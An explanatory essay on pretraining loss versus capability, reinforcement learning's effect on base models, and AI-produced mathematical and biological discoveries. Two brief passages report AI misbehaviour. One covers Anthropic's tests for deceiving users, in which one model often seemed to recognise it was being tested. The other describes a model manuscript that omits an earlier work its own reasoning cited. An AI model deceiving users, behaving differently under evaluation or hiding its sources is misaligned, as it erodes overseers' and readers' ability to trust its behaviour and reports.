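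Mowshowitz notes that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the switch to reasoning models. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

Capability scores kept rising during those years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores have grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and did more reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Many people credit that second speed-up to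 coding agents, which help with AI development, but nostalgebraist asks whether it happened because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

The loss record complicates that explanation, which is attractive because it needs only one cause for both speed-ups. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026, so better prediction could account for some of its speed-up, but OpenAI's speed-up came while its loss was flat.

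### Why loss and ability can part ways

Neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a jump when OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, although one would expect a jump if loss tracked intelligence. According to Techkoll's summary, the METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggested in December that this is because models differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens, as well as in how well they predict each one. The capability indexes let models write as much as they need, so a model can score higher by using long outputs better, even if its base model's loss stays the same.

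On this account, OpenAI's models improved in 2024 and 2025 mainly by learning to use more tokens, and in 2026 more by predicting each token better. Their overall ability could then rise steadily even though the main source of improvement changed. This is only a hypothesis, from a short note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its full reports. But it fits another OpenAI finding, mentioned by 机器之心, that models can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning as loss falls. Loss might be a good measure of a model's ability only when the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

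Similarly, a student who learns more mathematical facts gets better at answering immediately, while one who learns to check each line and start again after a mistake will solve problems they couldn't solve before, even if they have learned no new facts.

### Progress at a fixed loss

A few pairs of models can mislead. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a November 2026 post on LessWrong, used 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text that had appeared after all the models' training data ended, adjusted it for differences in tokens, and fitted the equation

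capability score = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The last coefficient, c, is the expected difference in score between two models with the same loss released a year apart. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so c is 52 per cent of that rise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent.

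So about half of the progress in open models seems to have accompanied better prediction, and the rest seems to have come from other sources. The equation accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores. This estimate barely changes with the kind of text used to measure loss, but it shifts more when the analysis covers only one developer's models.

"Elsewhere" could cover many things, because the date stands in for everything that changed over those 18 months. Better reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, but so is training on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which would raise scores more than ability. Ivanov is also not sure the result holds for the leading closed models. If companies agreed to cap loss, they would put more effort into everything else, and progress at a fixed loss might speed up.

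### Doubts about the measurements

The case against loss as a measure of ability relies heavily on the long flat stretch in OpenAI's curve, but Mowshowitz reports several doubts about whether that stretch is real. OpenAI admits that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

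OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old method and 900 under the new one, and both models give the whole file the same probability. If the old model's loss is 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. The new model has the same total over fewer tokens, so its loss per token is 910 / 900, or about 1.01. A real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore look like no improvement. This can't explain why GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, unless the method changed again between them.

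The text is all code, and Ord has objected that newer models train on more code, which would make them look better at prediction in general than they are. Ivanov's results weaken this objection somewhat, because losses on web text and on code were strongly correlated across the open models, but the results didn't include OpenAI's models.

Loss is also easy to change without changing ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has an infinite loss but could have any level of ability. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's more realistic examples include changing the schedule for the end of training or adding a training objective. Either could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Companies have no reason to do this today, so it matters mostly for regulation, but it confirms that the link between loss and ability depends on how companies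 currently train models and might not hold if they trained them differently.

### Many attempts by a base model

If a model gets much better while its loss stays the same, reinforcement learning may have taught it something new, or may have made it better at using what it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

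pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, a base model solves the first in 30 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model is already ahead when each gets ten. This is because the base model sometimes finds an approach that the trained model no longer uses.

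Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one or a few attempts. As the number of attempts grew into the hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The base models also gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' correct solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more efficient at finding solutions already within their range, but tends to narrow that range. Training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, extended its range.

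With hundreds of attempts, a model may also get an answer right by luck. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics contest common in such tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the solutions to hard problems by hand and found correct reasoning among them, and luck is unlikely to explain programs that pass a full set of tests. However, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, where they counted a mathematics problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, using another language model as the judge. By that standard, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even with many attempts.

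Whoever is right about range, pass@k overstates how useful the base model is for decisions. It counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct, but someone who needs the answer has to know which attempt that is. The base model's range is useful when a program can check the attempts. Otherwise, a user's results will be closer to the first row of the table, where the trained model is far better.

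### Better reasoning without further training

Karan and Du (2025) removed the need for a checker in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method gets better answers from a base model by changing only how a program picks tokens. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, which favours answers to which the model gives a high probability.

This differs from using a low temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers favours openings that lead to a few likely endings over those that lead to many unlikely ones. Suppose a solution can begin with opening A, which has a probability of 0.6, or opening B, which has a probability of 0.4. A leads to ten different endings, each with an overall probability of 0.06, while B leads to only one. At a temperature of 0.25, which raises each token's probability to the fourth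 power, the program picks A 84 per cent of the time. If it raises the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power instead, it picks B 99.5 per cent of the time, because B's single answer is far more likely than any of A's ten.

No program can list every possible answer, so the method uses an approximation. It starts with one answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, and decides whether to keep each new version by comparing the probabilities of the two. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, from about 50 to about 75 per cent. The same model after reinforcement learning reached about 79 per cent. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning hadn't covered, the method did slightly better than the trained model. Lowering the temperature, a setting available to every developer, was enough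 on its own to raise the mathematics score to about 69 per cent, which is most of the gain. The full method takes several times as much computing per answer.

This is some of the best support for the strong version of the claim, since nobody changed the weights or told the model which answers were right. It works when the model's most likely complete answers tend to be correct, as they often are in school mathematics. It would not help find the unknown cause of a disease, because the most likely answer is that nobody knows.

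Results also depend on the choice of model. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out habits the model already had, such as working through a problem in code. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Studies that rely on Qwen may therefore exaggerate the extent to which reinforcement learning merely draws out what a model can already do.

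### Abilities that appear after longer training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier studies stopped training too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. Researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They added a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, and periodically replaced that copy with the current model, so that training could continue without the model narrowing to a few answers.

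On some logic puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded reliably. Gains were largest where the original model was weakest. In areas where it was already strong, such as some of the mathematics, the trained model's advantage shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. However, the original model's developers had already trained it on reasoning written by a much larger model, so it was not a base model. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can add to an earlier stage of post-training, but not exactly what it adds to pretraining.

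*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a more controlled study. The researchers invented functions that alter strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so pretraining can't have supplied the answers. They first taught a model what each function does, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model then solved problems with longer chains than it had practised, and problems with functions it had never combined. Training it to predict the tokens of correct solutions to the same problems didn't produce this ability, and neither did reinforcement learning on single functions.

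This is a real addition, but it builds on abilities the model already had. Improving those abilities can make a large difference. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a base model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 10 billion attempts, which in practice means never. If practice on shorter proofs raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, it completes the proof 35 per cent of the time. Given the same facts, a supporter of Pachocki could say that the training only drew out ten things the base model could already do, while a critic could say that the model can now prove something it never would have proved.

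The dispute is therefore partly about words, since a base model gives every possible text some probability, however small. Experiments can test how close a problem must be to a model's existing abilities for reinforcement learning to make it solvable. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (December 2025) did this with small models trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so that the researchers knew everything the models had encountered. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could solve in 128 attempts only when the practice problems were hard for them but not out of reach. If the problems were too easy, it just made the models more reliable. The models could apply a skill to a different kind of story problem only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that kind.

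These experiments used small models and far less reinforcement learning than the leading companies now use. The capability scores for o1 and o3 show large gains at that scale, but a single score per model can't show whether GPT-4o's base model would have found the same solutions in a million attempts.

Better pretraining may also make later training work better. Anthropic post-trained Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as one batch, then tested them for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users. 机器之心 reports that scores improved with the strength of the base model, from 3.19 for Haiku to 2.67 for Fable, where lower is better. Kaplan thinks this suggests that stronger base models generalise better from the training that teaches them how to behave. He calls the evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the model that most often seemed to recognise that it was being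 tested. If the pattern holds, a company that cut back on pretraining and relied on heavy reinforcement learning would get a model that had less knowledge and was harder to train well.

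## Discoveries made by deployed systems

In autumn 2026, systems trained extensively after pretraining produced proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades, found an unfamiliar enzyme system and designed new proteins. The evidence from mathematics is the strongest, because a computer can check a proof step by step, while biological findings need laboratory tests.

### Hundreds of open problems at once

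On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it attempted.

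Most of the results took little human work. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the majority came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. The model attempted about 11 problems for each one on which it made progress, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about 11 times that estimate, which is still cheap for problems on which people had spent years.

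About 42 per cent of the problems came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Someone still has to check that the Lean version states the original problem correctly, but this is much less work than checking the proof. One paper is 199 pages long, and the Lean statement of its main result takes nine lines. Human readers have to check the other proofs. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a warning from OpenAI's repository that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the collection and repaired 14 others.

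### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the results with a Lean proof is the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A *unique game* is a puzzle with many variables, each of which can take one of k values. Every constraint links two variables so that either variable's value determines the other's. With the values 0 to 4, for example, a constraint might require B to be three steps after A, wrapping from 4 back to 0. If A is 2, B must be 0.

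The puzzle is easy if all the constraints can hold at once. You pick a variable, try each of its values in turn, and use the constraints to work out the values of all the others until you find a value that causes no contradiction. This method fails if even 1 per cent of the constraints have to be broken, because you don't know which ones to ignore.

The conjecture is that, for any small ε and δ, there is some number of possible values, k, for which it is *NP-hard* to distinguish puzzles where at least 1 − ε of the constraints can hold together from puzzles where at most δ can. With both set to 0.01, this means distinguishing puzzles that are at least 99 per cent solvable from puzzles that are at most 1 per cent solvable. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, and most researchers believe no such method exists.

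The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard technique called semidefinite programming is NP-hard. One of these problems is Max-Cut, where the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. OpenAI's model also proved this without using the conjecture.

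### What is new in the proof

The proof gives a fast way to turn any 3SAT formula, a type of NP-hard logic puzzle, into a unique game. If the formula has a solution, nearly all of the game's constraints can be satisfied at once; otherwise, hardly any can. Proofs of this kind usually encode each answer as a long string, then test whether the string is a genuine encoding by comparing its values at random places. The test must accept genuine encodings almost every time and reject fake ones.

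Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, identifies the main new part as a "latent alphabet gadget". It hides the answer inside a longer string of bits x and recovers it with a rule C. Shifting the string by a value k shifts the answer by the same amount:

C(x + k) = C(x) + k

The test adds random noise a to the string, chosen so that the answer hardly ever changes:

P(C(x + a) ≠ C(x)) ≤ p

Here p is a small number fixed in advance. The noise must also be easy to detect using linear checks, each of which adds up some of the bits and tests whether the total is odd or even. Every large enough set of independent checks on the answer must detect the noise at least one time in eight.

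If the rule C were linear, it couldn't meet both requirements. Its own output bits would be such a set of checks, so noise that they detected one time in eight would also change the answer one time in eight. The model's rule is nonlinear. It is built up from a small block that multiplies pairs of numbers,

Q(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂)

with such blocks nested inside one another over many levels. Once the linear checks can detect the noise, the proof can apply an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra without changing it. Xie notes that three researchers had tried to get round the same difficulty in 2018 with more complicated tests, but couldn't fit those tests into a full proof. The model kept the simpler test and changed the noise.

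Xie's judgements of what is new are provisional because they began as readings by an AI model. But Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, also thinks the construction is new. She wrote, in messages that her husband, Aaronson, quotes in his post, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". It uses neither of the two codes that specialists would have expected, and she called it "alien craziness". She also thinks that the paper is so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help, and that a more natural proof may exist.

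Specialists were still making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, and that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result before OpenAI's proof came out. The model therefore completed work that specialists had already advanced a long way, using their theorems and adding a step they had not found.

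According to Xie, the summary of the model's reasoning shows that the conjecture came up as a subgoal, after a prompt about the limits of semidefinite programming. Choosing a good subgoal is a research decision, although any specialist would have known that this famous conjecture was relevant.

### New ideas and old theorems

Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups of results and often found that they used an established theorem in an area where nobody seemed to have applied it before. For example, one proof settles a long-standing question about an infinite group called Thompson's group F by using a 1983 theorem about functions on infinite-dimensional spaces. This resembles Don Swanson's discovery about fish oil, which also connected ideas that were already in print. A model trained on most of mathematics has an advantage in finding such connections over a person who has read only one field.

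Some of the apparent originality comes from missing citations. In one case, the summary of the model's reasoning mentions a closely related earlier work six times, but the manuscript omits it. Xie also found no new theory broad enough to reshape a field. But at least one of the model's inventions has already been useful elsewhere. Xie used a lemma from a proof about three-layer logic circuits to prove a new result about circuits with any fixed number of layers.

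### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's October collection included a proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that this result didn't come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

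In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The October result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), and the Riemann hypothesis lowers this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, the limit falls from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

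Aaronson (2026) reported the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The title is a joke about people who still dismiss language models as parrots, although many readers took it literally. The proof refutes one version of the parrot claim, that models can only repeat or lightly reword their training data, because no earlier text contained a proof of the hypothesis.

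*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of who did what in a recent proof about the limits of quantum computers. Turturean chose the problem and built the harness, the software in which copies of an unreleased Anthropic model worked. The copies searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised other copies. The model then drafted the paper, and Turturean edited it. The mathematics came from the model, but the harness partly determined how the copies divided the work and checked one another, so the result doesn't show that a single model working alone would have been enough.

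### Why proofs suit both training and discovery

Reinforcement learning depends on a grader that can recognise a right answer, and a proof checker does this very well. It also runs at any hour and at little cost, so a model can practise on far more problems than people could mark.

The same checker makes an unreliable model useful for discovery. Specialists would need years to find 400 good proofs among 4,000 long arguments, but if the arguments are written in Lean, a computer can discard the failures automatically. A high failure rate then wastes only computing time.

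Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, bases an objection on this advantage. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it trained the model, and Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, suggests that the model may only be "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data", with no ability outside areas where a program can check the answer. The mathematical results can't rule this out. They come from the one field where nearly every answer can be checked without running an experiment or relying on opinion, so biology is a better test of the objection.

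### An enzyme system in DNA databases

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend against viruses. It stores fragments of viral DNA and uses them to guide an enzyme that cuts matching DNA. Scientists have adapted it to edit genes, so a similar system could be valuable. If all the agents ran the whole time, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours, more than two years of continuous work for a single agent.

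DNA is a good test of pattern recognition beyond language because a genome is a string of four letters with no sentences, and public databases hold far more genomes than people have studied closely. But a database can't show what an enzyme does, so a biologist has to make the enzyme and test it in a test tube or a living cell. As of early October, the function of Claude's CRISPR-like system was still unknown, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

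CNN also reported a dispute over who found it first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

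If the two teams worked independently, their agreement makes the pattern more likely to be real, but it also means that Claude matched a team of specialists rather than finding something they had all missed. If people told the agents where to look, the agents mainly contributed a very fast search. The case for the agents would be strongest if Anthropic published the full instructions they received and a record of how they narrowed the search.

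In biology, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has found something new, because a laboratory may have known it for a year before publishing. This is much less of an issue in mathematics, where it is widely known which famous problems are open.

### Proteins from general-purpose models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists can write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can bind to. Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target is often an early step in developing a drug. Researchers usually do this with specialised models trained on protein sequences and structures.

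OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarises a news report in Nature.

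That rate is low for a finished product but useful in a laboratory. If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, testing 20 designs would produce at least one success about 90 per cent of the time (1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90). But designs for the same target often fail for the same reason, so a difficult target would need more designs. A protein that binds to its target may also be unstable, toxic or useless as a treatment.

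The 11 per cent success rate is for the whole system, including specialised biology models that helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. These models might have raised the rate by turning GPT-6.2's rough plan into a chain that folds properly, or by discarding weak designs before anyone made them. To measure GPT-6.2's contribution, a laboratory could run the specialised models without it on the same five targets and compare the results. The comparison matters because several systems for forecasting time series performed as well or better once researchers removed the language model.

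Even so, the experiment weakens Marcus's objection that such systems may have no ability outside fields where a program can check the answers. No program could confirm in advance that a protein would bind, yet GPT-6.2 contributed designs that worked. But a different model wrote OpenAI's October proofs, so the protein results don't show how general that model is.

### What the systems had besides text

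None of these systems learned from text prediction alone. Their developers also trained them on program code and on data such as images, used reinforcement learning, and gave them tools. Reinforcement learning can sometimes enable a model to find solutions it couldn't find before, so a proof by a finished model doesn't show that its base model could have found it.

OpenAI's timetable raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says that the company began training the new model on 28 August, and that it had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. If this was a new round of pretraining, better prediction may explain much of the success. If it was reinforcement learning on top of an existing base model, the later stage explains most of it. OpenAI's prediction loss fell sharply in 2026, which fits the first explanation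 but doesn't rule out the second.

The discoveries are good evidence for the weak version of the claim. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture builds on several decades of published theorems. A system that began reinforcement learning without knowing them would have had to either rediscover them all or look them up, which requires being able to read mathematics. These models learned to read mathematics by predicting text, and most likely learned many of the theorems that way too.

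A test of the strong version would give the base model the same problems and proof checker, with as many attempts as practical. Scoring would be easy because Lean checks the proofs. Only the companies can run this test on the models behind these proofs, because they haven't released the base models.

### Successes that companies choose to announce

Companies announce successes more often than failures, which makes their systems look more reliable than they are. In August 2026, OpenAI published an earlier model's solutions to ten problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each solution, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

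The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted. The success rate was about 9 per cent, far below the 45 per cent in an earlier announcement, probably because the problems or the effort were different. However, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. A prompt that suggests a promising approach contributes more to a proof than one that only states the problem, and outsiders can't tell which kind produced most of the other proofs.

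Selection matters less for the claim that such discoveries are possible. The Riemann hypothesis has a proof regardless of how many other problems the same models failed to solve. A 9 per cent success rate is also remarkable for open problems, since nearly everyone who had tried them before failed, and people seldom publish their failures either.

The number of searches run matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on such a system. Anthropic's enzyme search could have been the only one the company ran or the best of a hundred, and a laboratory with a limited budget would need to know which before paying for its own search.
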